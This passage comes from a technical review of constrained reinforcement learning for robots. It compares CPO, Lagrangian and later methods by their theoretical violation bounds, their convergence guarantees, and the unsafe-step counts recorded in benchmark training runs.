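Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrower safe area. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" trained on both tasks, and a simple humanoid trained on Circle only. They ran the point mass with five random seeds per task and the other robots with ten.

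The main baseline was a Lagrangian method called primal-dual optimization (PDO). It took the same trust-region steps as CPO but started its multiplier at zero and adjusted it gradually. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there in all five tasks. PDO usually finished within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected earlier in training.

The clearest difference came in Ant-Circle. PDO's cost stayed roughly within the limit for about 350 updates, or 35 million steps at 100,000 steps per update, then spiked when the ant learned to run. Running required a higher multiplier, and PDO could not raise it fast enough. In the point-mass tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce reward. A high starting value might not have helped the ant, because PDO could have lowered the multiplier long before the ant learned to run.

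Large batches probably contributed to CPO's accuracy. Episodes in Point-Gather lasted 15 steps, so an update with 50,000 steps used more than 3,300 episodes. At the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, the standard error of the measured cost is about 5 percent of the limit. With 30 episodes, the standard error would be nearly 60 percent of the limit. However, with such a large batch, a policy exactly at the limit picks up about 330 bombs before the next update.

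CPO had a further safety margin in every task except Point-Gather. A small neural network learned to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass, 20 for the others). Achiam and colleagues added this prediction to the cost:

C⁺ = C + (predicted probability of entering an unsafe state)

C⁺ adds the network's prediction, multiplied by 0.01 in Ant-Gather, to the cost C. Since the added term is never negative, keeping C⁺ within the limit also keeps C within it. The prediction also turns a sparse binary cost into one that rises as the agent nears an unsafe state. However, the network has to learn from unsafe states the agent has already entered, so it offers little protection at the start of training.

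The main learning curves for these four tasks plot C⁺, not the true cost or the number of unsafe steps. The true cost was lower than C⁺. In a separate comparison of true costs, the predictor compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, while CPO without it came close to satisfying the constraint. The best 2017 results therefore come from CPO with a tightened constraint. Ray and colleagues later found much larger violations with CPO in their Safety Gym benchmark.

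### Later designs

CPO's recovery step gives up on reward until the policy is back near the budget. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this with an algorithm called PCPO. It takes a TRPO step towards higher reward and then projects the result onto the nearest policy whose linearized cost is within the budget. For a policy that starts within the budget, their worst-case bound is the same as CPO's. For one that exceeds it by x, the bound replaces δ with

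δ + x²/(2·bᵀH⁻¹b)

In the earlier example, the excess was 15 and one CPO update could lower the cost by 3, so the extra term is 0.25. This raises the slack from 1,400ε to about 7,100ε at γ = 0.99. PCPO tries to remove the whole excess in one update, which requires leaving the region where the surrogate is reliable.

Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 percent more reward than earlier methods across versions of Gather and Circle and two traffic-control tasks. They used δ = 0.0001 for every algorithm, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. This may have favoured PCPO, since a smaller δ shortens CPO's recovery steps but does not limit PCPO's projection. Their proof covers projection by KL divergence and assumes a convex constraint set. In the experiments, projection by Euclidean distance between parameters satisfied the constraints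 better than KL projection did, but made the reward less stable.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) removes the expensive calculations with H. Its algorithm, FOCOPS, first finds the best update among all possible policies, including those the neural network cannot represent. According to *CSPO* (2026), when the current policy is within the budget the solution is

π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − λ·A_C(s, a))/η)

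Suppose λ = 20 and a long stride has a reward advantage of 3 but adds 0.1 expected falls. Its net advantage is 3 − 2 = 1, so it becomes more probable. FOCOPS then fits the network to π*. The worst-case bound on violations for FOCOPS is approximate, and an imperfect fit can add cost that the calculation of π* did not include.

Two other designs change PPO's objective. P3O subtracts a penalty κ·max(0, L_C − d), which is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. If κ is too small, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the penalty for a violation. Interior-point policy optimization adds (1/t)·log(d − J_C), which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget and so discourages the policy from getting close to it. However, the logarithm is undefined for an over-budget policy, so the method needs a starting policy that is within budget or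 a separate way to recover. It also relies on measured costs, which can be below the budget when the true cost is above it.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) keeps CPO's approach but limits the expected maximum cost in an episode instead of the expected total. The method tracks the highest cost so far and counts only increases in that maximum. If a robot's contact forces over four steps are 2, 5, 3 and 9, the increases are 2, 3, 0 and 4, which add up to the maximum of 9. Because the maximum is a sum, a trust-region method can estimate and constrain it like any other cost. If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the probability of at least one unsafe step.

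When costs vary in severity, limiting an episode's expected maximum cost still allows rare, severe violations. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore limit the mean of the maximum plus k times its variance. An episode's maximum stays below this sum with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance any policy can have. For k = 10, this is 99 percent when ψ = 1 but only 50 percent when ψ = 0.01. The guarantee is weakest for systems in which some policy has very low variance.

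Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability p that an episode's total cost exceeds d. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any cost distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. It guarantees the limit whenever

s·√(1/p − 1) ≤ d − μ

For p = 2 percent, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. In tests on three simulated tasks with 30 seeds each, an average of 0.2, 1.1 and 1.6 percent of episodes exceeded the limit, compared with 3.0, 6.0 and 4.1 percent for a version of CPO with the same 2 percent target. The extra safety reduced reward, for example from 203 to 81 on an ant task with a limited battery.

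These figures cover only the second half of training, so they leave out the most dangerous policies. On two of the tasks, every run settled on policies that violated the Cantelli condition, but their average violation rates stayed below 2 percent because Cantelli's inequality is so conservative. The theory gives little assurance about the earlier policies either. Its worst-case bound has the same 1/(1 − γ)² factor as CPO's, which makes it infinite here because the experiments did not discount costs.

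### Robust safe gradient flow

The most ambitious recent guarantee comes from Mestres and colleagues, who extend a method called robust safe gradient flow, or RSGF-RL. Let V = J_C − d, so that a policy is within the budget when V ≤ 0. Each update finds the direction ξ closest to the direction of improving reward, subject to

αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and moves the policy's parameters by hξ. When the policy is well within the budget, αV is strongly negative and the step may raise the cost. At the limit, any step has to lower it. The term with β leaves a margin for curvature, which CPO's straight-line constraint lacks.

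If L limits how quickly the gradient of V can change, then

V_next ≤ (1 − αh)·V − (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖²

When h is smaller than both β/L and 1/α, a safe policy therefore stays safe, with no slack. For example, if αh = 0.1 and the policy averages 10 falls fewer than its budget, the next policy will average at least 9 fewer than the budget.

This result requires exact values of V and its gradient. Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker version for estimates from sampled episodes. With high probability, a policy that starts safe never exceeds the budget by more than a residual amount, and one that starts unsafe moves towards that limit over time. The residual depends on bias and sampling error, and includes the squared error in the cost gradient divided by 2α(β − Lh). The guarantee applies to expected cost or the probability of an unsafe episode, so it permits some unsafe episodes during training.

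The proof assumes a smooth cost, a small enough step size, bounded estimates and an allowed direction at every update. The number of episodes it requires also grows with the number of policy parameters. The network for the humanoid squatting task has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate lies between −1 and 1, the tolerated error is 0.1, and the chance of failure over the run's roughly 6,000 updates is 1 percent, the formula requires about 900 million episodes for each update. The experiment used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each.

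The humanoid settings would make the bound weak even with enough data. With α = 0.00002 and β = 1, a gradient error of 0.1 adds at least 250 to the residual, while a binary cost discounted at 0.99 can total at most 100. With h = 0.5, the theorem guarantees only a 6 percent reduction in an unsafe policy's initial excess over the whole run. With the drone setting of α = 0.1, the same gradient error could add as little as 0.05 to the residual.

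In practice, RSGF-RL runs a normal PPO update and keeps the result if the step satisfies the inequality. Otherwise it uses the closest allowed step, and shortens it if the policy would change too much. If no direction satisfies the inequality, it takes a step to reduce the cost. Using the PPO step in place of the true reward gradient introduces bias. For squatting, the method estimates the cost from segments of about half a second, while an episode lasts ten seconds. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on sample size and step size, and that they have no tight bounds on the biases.

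The theory also covers a direct limit on the probability of any unsafe step in an episode, but this version tended to stall learning, and the experiments use a cumulative cost instead. Without discounting, the cumulative cost constraint would limit the probability of an unsafe episode to 10 percent for the humanoid and 5 percent for the drone, but the experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. For a 500-step humanoid episode, the paper's correction raises the 10 percent limit to about 300 percent, so satisfying the discounted constraint guarantees nothing about the whole episode.

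The empirical results are much better than these bounds. Mestres and colleagues tested RSGF-RL on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to walk, squat and crawl, with five seeds per task. The walking constraints limited how far the robot could sink or tilt and kept its centre of pressure within its feet's support area. RSGF-RL produced far fewer episodes with violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. RSGF-RL was safer there than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

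In the drone task, a small Crazyflie had to reach changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which flew towards it. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned about as much task reward as PPO. Even with penalties for approaching obstacles, PPO sacrificed safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

The final policies then ran on a real G1 and a real Crazyflie without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations support using RSGF-RL to train in simulation before deployment, but they do not test whether a robot could learn this way on hardware. The squatting policy took about 590 million simulated steps to train, which would take a single robot about 137 days at 50 steps per second.

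## What convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods say about violations along the way

CPO's bound applies to every update, though it is often too loose to be informative. Most proofs about Lagrangian methods instead show that training eventually reaches the best policy within the budget. Whether such a theorem helps a robot that is still learning depends on whether it covers an ideal optimum, a random draw from all the policies of the run, or the last policy. Only a few recent results bound the violations of all the policies during training.

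### Zero duality gap

Take the robot with two gaits again. The fast gait earns 100 per episode with ten falls, the careful one earns 50 with none, and the budget is d = 2. For a given multiplier λ, a Lagrangian method looks for the policy with the highest J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). The highest value it can reach is the dual function, which for this robot is

D(λ) = max(100 − 10λ, 50) + 2λ

A policy within the budget has J_C − d ≤ 0, so its score is at least its reward, and D(λ) can never fall below the best reward available within the budget. Here D(4) = 68 and D(6) = 62, and the minimum is D(5) = 60. The best mixture of the two gaits also earns 60, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the minimum of D and the best constrained reward, is zero.

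Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs that meets Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy strictly below the budget. This holds even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Their proof represents each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Reward and cost are linear in this measure, and a weighted average of two policies' measures is itself the measure of some policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which rules out a gap when Slater's condition holds. For neural networks, the remaining gap shrinks towards zero as the network becomes able to represent policies more accurately.

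The theorem assumes that the robot's dynamics are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a duality gap appears when the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a range, and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that a zero duality gap does not provide a way to find the policy. Even with the correct multiplier, λ = 5, both gaits have the same score, so running fast in every episode, at eight falls over budget, scores as well as the safe mixture. At λ = 4.9, the fast gait scores higher. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn against fixing the multiplier and treating what remains as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, a mistake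 known as the scalarization fallacy.

### Why a slow multiplier means many violations

Classical convergence proofs rely on time-scale separation. The multiplier's step size becomes so small relative to the policy's that the policy reaches its best response to each λ before λ changes noticeably. The multiplier then descends the convex function D towards its minimum.

Suppose the robot with two gaits starts training with λ = 0 and a step size of α = 0.05. The best response is the fast gait, which exceeds the budget by eight falls per episode, so λ rises by 0.4 per update and takes 13 updates to pass 5. At 30 episodes per update, the robot falls 3,900 times. If the policy needs 20 updates to settle after each change in λ, the total could approach 78,000.

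The same argument gives a minimum for any run. An update can raise λ by at most α times the measured excess over the budget. A multiplier that climbs from 0 to λ\* therefore requires

sum of excesses ≥ λ\*/α

In the example, the minimum is 5/0.05 = 100 and the actual sum is 13 × 8 = 104. Halving α doubles the minimum, so the small steps that the convergence proof relies on also increase the total violation that must occur before convergence.

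Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, note that the Lagrangian method guarantees nothing about the policies it generates during training, since the current λ may lead to an unsafe one. Efroni and colleagues make the same criticism of Lagrangian methods in general, including the 2018 method of Tessler and co-authors, whose convergence proof uses time-scale separation. Ding and colleagues note that even with a guarantee about the limit, a method can converge arbitrarily slowly and overshoot at any finite time.

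### Guarantees for an average

Other proofs do give a rate of convergence, but for a mixture policy. To run a mixture policy, the robot draws one of the T policies from training at random and follows it for an episode. The reason its cost converges is visible in the multiplier update. Since λ never rises by less than α(J_C − d), adding up the updates from λ = 0 gives

average of (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ λ_T/(αT)

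If the multiplier stays below 10 and α = 0.05, the average excess after 1,000 updates is at most 0.2 falls per episode, but individual policies can exceed the limit by much more.

Suppose a policy's expected cost alternates between 10 above and 10 below the budget d for 1,000 updates. The signed differences add up to 0, so the mixture policy meets the budget exactly. The excesses alone add up to 500 × 10 = 5,000. With 30 episodes per policy, that is 150,000 units of cost above the budget. The multiplier alternately rises and falls by 0.5, so it shows no trend. The last policy is 10 over or 10 under the budget, depending on when the engineer stops training.

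In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider mixture policies dangerous because a policy drawn at random may greatly exceed the limit. A mixture also requires storing every policy. In practice, people deploy the last policy, which the theorem does not cover.

When a robot trains on hardware, though, it runs each policy in turn, so the average cost over policies is also the average cost of the training run. A bound on this average limits the cost rate, which is useful for costs that add up, such as gearbox wear, but not for collisions.

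### Weak and strong regret

Regret measures how much a learner loses over a run compared with the best policy within the budget. For the constraint, theorists call the signed sum of J_C(π_k) − d over K episodes the weak violation. They call the summed excess, which leaves out the negative terms, the strong violation.

Reward regret has two matching versions, which sum J(π\*) − J(π_k), where π\* is the best policy within the budget. This difference can be negative because an over-budget policy can earn more than π\*. The fast gait earns 100 and π\* earns 60, so each episode with the fast gait lowers the weak reward regret by 40.

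Strong violation also limits how often large excesses occur, because if the total is R, at most R/x episodes can exceed the budget by x or more. In the alternating example, counting each policy once, at most 5,000/10 = 500 policies can exceed the budget by 10 or more, which is the true number. The weak total of 0 gives no such limit. Theorists look for totals that grow more slowly than K, because the average excess per episode then falls to zero.

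*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses a weak measure of violation. It takes the positive part only after summing over all episodes, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

### Progress on strong regret

Efroni and colleagues analysed two kinds of algorithm for problems with finitely many states and actions. The first solves a linear program in every episode, with a variable for each combination of time step, state and action. Its strong violation grows in proportion to √K. The second kind is Lagrangian and needs much less computation, but they could bound only its weak violation. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

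Even the stronger bound is of little use for a robot. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is √(S·N·H⁴·K), where S is the number of states, N the largest number of possible next states, H the episode length, and K the number of episodes. The excess cannot be more than H per episode, so the bound is informative only when K exceeds S·N·H². With 1,000 states, ten possible next states and 1,000 steps per episode, that takes ten billion episodes, or more than 6,000 years at 20 seconds each.

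Müller and colleagues obtained a √K bound on strong violation in 2023 with an augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the linear penalty on cost with a squared one:

maximize J(π) − (1/2η)·max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))²

The penalty for one more fall is now max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), so it rises with the policy's own cost within a single update. The fast gait earns five extra units of reward per fall, so more falls improve the objective only while the penalty is below 5. With η = 0.5 and λ = 0, even ten falls raise the penalty only to 4, and the robot runs fast in every episode. The multiplier then rises to 4. The next policy averages four falls, where the penalty reaches 5, and the third averages exactly two. An ordinary Lagrangian method with the same step size would use the fast gait for its first two policies, raise λ to 8, and then switch completely to the careful gait.

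In return, the method needs a known policy strictly below the budget, which it runs first to learn about the environment. For a problem with only five states, five actions and five steps, and a safe policy one unit below the budget, the formula for the length of this phase gives about 300,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* removed the need for a known safe policy in 2024. Its algorithm adds two regularization terms of strength τ, following an idea of Ding and colleagues. One rewards randomness in the policy, so the policy shifts gradually between gaits as λ changes. The other pulls the multiplier towards zero:

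λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d))

Both dampen the oscillation but shift the point where training settles. The multiplier stops changing when J_C − d = τλ, so with λ = 5 and τ = 0.1 the policy settles half a fall above the budget. Ding and colleagues suggest tightening the constraint to compensate. The 2024 bound on strong violation grows as K^0.93, so halving the guaranteed average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

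*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of order √K on both strong measures, using a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is zero when the estimated cost is within the budget and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraints. The higher value is large enough that the penalty for exceeding the budget outweighs any extra reward. The algorithm requires ρ as an input. It also estimates costs optimistically, so it treats unfamiliar actions as safer than their observed costs indicate.

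*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) bounds the strong violation by a constant, up to logarithmic factors. Its algorithm, FlexDOME, combines regularization with a safety margin that tightens the budget and shrinks in proportion to k^(−1/6). The strong reward regret rises to K^(5/6).

| Work | Growth of violation with K | Type | Main requirement besides finite states |
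|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | strong | solving a linear program in each episode |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | √K | weak | a strictly safe policy exists |
| Müller and colleagues | √K | strong | a known strictly safe policy |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | K^0.93 | strong | a strictly safe policy exists |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | strong | a known safety margin ρ |
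| Zuo and colleagues | constant | strong | a strictly safe policy exists |

FlexDOME's constant can be very large. At first the margin may be so large that no policy can meet the tightened budget, and the proof counts each of these episodes as a violation of the maximum size. Their number is on the order of (H³C)³, where H is the episode length and C depends on the size of the problem. Even with C = 1 and five-step episodes, this is about two million. Zuo and colleagues found the theoretical margin too conservative and multiplied it by 0.00001 in their experiments on random problems with 20 states. FlexDOME then stayed close to zero violation, while an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating. This is good evidence for combining a margin with regularization, but the theorem does not cover the margins they used.

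### Guarantees for the last policy

Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy, with no averaging, is within ε of the optimal reward and at most ε over the budget. Ding and colleagues gave the first such results with explicit rates for methods that update the policy and multiplier together at the same speed. One of their algorithms uses regularization, and the other uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from recent gradients to counter the oscillation.

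The May 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues proves last-iterate convergence to within an error ε for an augmented Lagrangian method, using a number of policy-gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) improves this to 1/ε² with a nested method that solves the policy problem accurately before each change of the multiplier. A simpler method, with one policy update per multiplier update, needs a number proportional to 1/ε^3.5. To cut the error tenfold, the nested method needs about 100 times as many evaluations, the simpler one about 3,200 times as many, and the May method a million times as many.

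These are the best general rates known in 2026 without a coverage assumption, which requires every state to be a possible starting state. For a legged robot, that would include states halfway through a fall. Some earlier methods need only about ln(1/ε) evaluations, but they assume coverage and have other limitations, such as handling only one constraint, having constants that may be unbounded, or achieving the rate only for very small ε.

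A fast convergence rate for the last policy does not guarantee a safe training run. The 1/ε^3.5 result starts with λ = 0 and requires an initial policy that is already close to optimal for that multiplier. The nested method also starts at λ = 0 and solves that problem accurately before its first multiplier update. This is the wrong starting point for a physical robot, because cost has no weight at λ = 0 and the robot would first have to master the fast gait, which has ten falls per episode.

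### Pessimism and the need for a safe start

Algorithms that aim for zero violation use pessimistic cost estimates. Suppose a robot running a new policy would fall an estimated 1.6 times per episode, give or take 0.8, and the budget is 2 falls per episode. A pessimistic algorithm uses the upper figure, 2.4, and rejects the policy, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure, 0.8, and runs the policy to learn more. Once other data narrow the uncertainty to 0.3, the upper figure drops to 1.9 and the pessimistic algorithm may run the policy too.

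At the start of training, almost every policy has a wide range of possible costs, so a pessimistic algorithm would reject them all. It needs one policy known to be safe, preferably by some margin. If the robot falls once per episode under the known policy and might fall ten times under an untested one, it can use the untested policy in one episode out of nine and still average at most two falls. If it already falls twice under the known policy, it has no room to explore. Müller and colleagues consider a known safe policy realistic in many applications and give the example of a race car that stays on the track by driving very slowly. They cite earlier algorithms by Liu and co-authors (2021) and Bura and co-authors (2022) that make the same assumption.

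A "zero" or "bounded" violation result can refer to different kinds of violation. According to Zuo and colleagues, the primal-dual method in the 2021 work keeps only the weak violation constant, because the total safety margin over the run offsets the total violation. DOPE, by Bura and co-authors, aims never to use an over-budget policy during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* places DOPE among methods that have strong guarantees for finite state spaces but do not scale well to continuous ones.

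*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to continuous states by drawing many possible models of the robot's dynamics and requiring each policy to stay within the budget in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close to the true dynamics, the robot is safe with high probability. The number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With illustrative constants (a norm bound of 2 and a small-ball exponent of 1), 95 percent confidence requires nearly 490,000 models for four state variables and about 10¹⁶ for twelve. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice, but the formal guarantee does not cover those smaller samples.

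Chow and colleagues also start from a policy that is already within the budget. They use it to set a limit on how much expected cost a new policy may add at each state, and project every update onto these limits. In theory this keeps all later policies within the budget, but the guarantee ignores the critic's errors. In all of these results, "zero violation" means that no policy is over budget, so falls can still happen.

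### Assumptions that fail on a robot

Most of the regret algorithms count visits to each state and action, and tighten their error bounds as the counts grow. Dividing each of a robot's twelve joint angles into ten intervals produces 10¹² states, even without velocities, and the robot would never visit most of them twice. A neural network generalizes between similar states, but it does not provide the error bounds that the counts do.

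The rates for the last policy assume exact gradients, and therefore exact knowledge of J_C. A robot can only estimate J_C from a batch of episodes, and when falls are rare, most batches contain none. One gradient evaluation in a theorem could correspond to thousands of episodes on hardware. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore separates results that assume access to gradients or sufficient coverage from results where the agent must explore, and counts complete episodes instead of gradient evaluations.

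The proofs use a strictly safe policy to bound the multiplier. If that policy has return J₀ and its cost is ξ below the budget, then λ\* is at most (J(π\*) − J₀)/ξ. For the two gaits, this bound is (60 − 50)/2 = 5, which is the exact value of λ\*. When the budget is zero, as it should be for injuries, strict feasibility fails because no policy can have a negative cost. Then ξ is zero and the proofs give no bound.

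The October results by Lu and colleagues extend to log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from normalization. The 1/ε^3.5 rate holds only if the approximation error shrinks in proportion to ε⁴, or to about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. Nobody can check this condition for a large neural network that controls a walking robot.

The proofs are still useful for deciding what to change. Lu and colleagues show that the ordinary primal-dual method oscillates even on a problem with a single state and two actions, so a larger network or a better critic would not by itself stop the oscillation. In the simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, a higher learning rate made the oscillation faster but not smaller, whereas regularization reduced its size. PID control of the multiplier is another way to add damping. The λ\*/α minimum is also a reason to start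 with a positive multiplier, since fewer falls are then needed to raise it to λ\*.

Better theory has not yet led to clearly better results on large simulated tasks. Lu and colleagues combined their augmented Lagrangian with PPO and tested it on continuous-control tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, where it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

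## How many violations benchmark training runs record

Proofs bound worst-case violations, which can be far from what a standard algorithm produces in an ordinary training run. Benchmarks measure ordinary runs by training many algorithms on the same simulated tasks and recording the constraint cost. Most published tables give only the final policy's cost, so the few that cover whole runs are the most useful for studying violations during training.

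### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019. A simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding things such as hazard circles, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The robot is Point, which turns and drives in a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. Each combination of robot and task has two constrained difficulty levels, for a total of 18 environments. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route. Any step with at least one unsafe interaction has a cost of 1.

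Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm on every task with three random seeds and the cost budget of 25, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. To average over tasks, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO. A cost rate of 0.5 therefore means half as many unsafe steps as PPO over the whole run. A final violation of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the budget at the end of training by half as much as PPO's did.

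| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO-Lagrangian took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO and finished training close to the budget. CPO took almost two thirds as many as PPO and was still far over budget at the end, but it earned more than three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian.

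The learning curves can be used to convert these ratios into counts. They plot the cost rate so far against the number of steps so far, and multiplying the two gives the number of unsafe steps. On the PointGoal1 task, the highest mark on the cost-rate axis is 0.08, which corresponds to 800,000 unsafe steps in a full run. If unconstrained PPO finished at that mark, the average ratios for the Point robot (0.278 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.514 for CPO) would give about 222,000 and 411,000 unsafe steps, compared with the 250,000 the budget allows.

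Of the three robots, Doggo most resembles a real legged machine, and it has the worst results. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian kept costs low, but their normalized returns were only 0.0 and 0.054. CPO's return was 0.552, but its final violation of 1.065 was higher than that of PPO, which has no cost constraint. If PPO's cost rate on Doggo were 0.1, CPO's rate, at 0.878 times PPO's, would mean 8.8 million unsafe steps per run.

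### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

Ray and colleagues (2019) say their results contradict those of Achiam and colleagues (2017), who found that CPO kept the cost near its limit. The two studies differ mostly on CPO, which exceeded the limit on almost every task in the 2019 experiments. The Lagrangian baseline usually finished within the limit in both.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's update and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. This is plausible, since a robot that faces a new layout in every episode needs a cost estimate that generalizes. Ray and colleagues also left out the failure predictor that tightened the constraint in most of the 2017 tasks. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CPO came close to the limit in 2017 even without it. Smaller batches may also have contributed, since each Point or Car update in Safety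 Gym used 30 episodes, compared with more than 3,300 in the 2017 Point-Gather task. These conditions all changed at once, so their effects cannot be separated using the 2019 experiments.

Later results support the explanation based on task difficulty. The tasks in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) are simple, such as steering a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. On these tasks, a primal-dual method caused significant violations during training, while CPO stayed safe, as in 2017.

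Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, includes navigation and velocity tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the navigation tasks penalize contact with hazards, displacing them or leaving a safe region, while the velocity tasks penalize exceeding a speed limit. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists final costs on 14 of these tasks after 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. CPO's final cost was within the limit on all six velocity tasks and above it on all eight navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was above the limit on one velocity task and five navigation tasks.

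CPO's average final cost on the navigation tasks was 40, compared with 33 for PPO-Lagrangian, 29 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 184 for unconstrained PPO. On Safety Gym's normalized scale, CPO's final violation comes to about 0.16, less than half the 0.36 that Ray and colleagues measured on their Point and Car tasks. The tasks differ, but implementation and tuning probably explain some of CPO's poor result in 2019.

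*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says Safety-Gymnasium is meant to test whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training. OmniSafe's table cannot show whether they can, because it contains no totals for whole runs.

### Aiming for zero cost

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) recorded costs over entire training runs for eight algorithms on 45 tasks. The robots included arms, a drone and several legged robots. All the algorithms used TRPO for the reward, so differences in safety came from how they handled cost. The constrained methods had a target cost of zero, and each result is an average over two seeds.

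None of the constrained methods reached zero cost. For the Point robot, which had to reach goals among eight hazards, the cost rates over 6 million steps correspond to a total cost of about 40,000 for unconstrained TRPO, 22,000 for CPO and 20,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian. For a four-legged ant trained for 30 million steps, the totals were about 291,000, 276,000 and 168,000. CPO's ant earned as much reward as TRPO's with only about 5 percent less cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by about 42 percent and reward by about 40 percent.

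Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern across the suite: Lagrangian methods give up reward for safety, while CPO and PCPO keep reward high but struggle to learn safe behaviour on complex robots. This agrees with the Safety Gym results, although two seeds are too few to rank algorithms with similar results.

### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

A robot that touches the edge of a hazard on 20 separate steps has the same total cost as one that stays inside for 20 steps in a row. Eckel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the length of the longest streak of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They keep the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a third of training. For the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they average only the worst tenth of batches, so a value of 0.8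 means the longest streaks in those batches lasted 80 percent of an episode on average.

The training runs used TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and three off-policy algorithms based on soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, SAC-LB replaces it with a smoothed logarithmic barrier, and WCSAC constrains the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with three seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table converts each algorithm's cost rate into a count of unsafe steps, assuming that each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The rates have only two decimal places, so each count could be off by up to 50,000.

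| Task | Algorithm | Final return | Final cost | Unsafe steps in training | EMCC in first, middle and last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.8 | 75 | 1.7 million | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| | CPO | 35.5 | 13 | 0.5 million | 0.57, 0.35, 0.29 |
| | SAC-Lag | 57.5 | 182 | 3.3 million | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |
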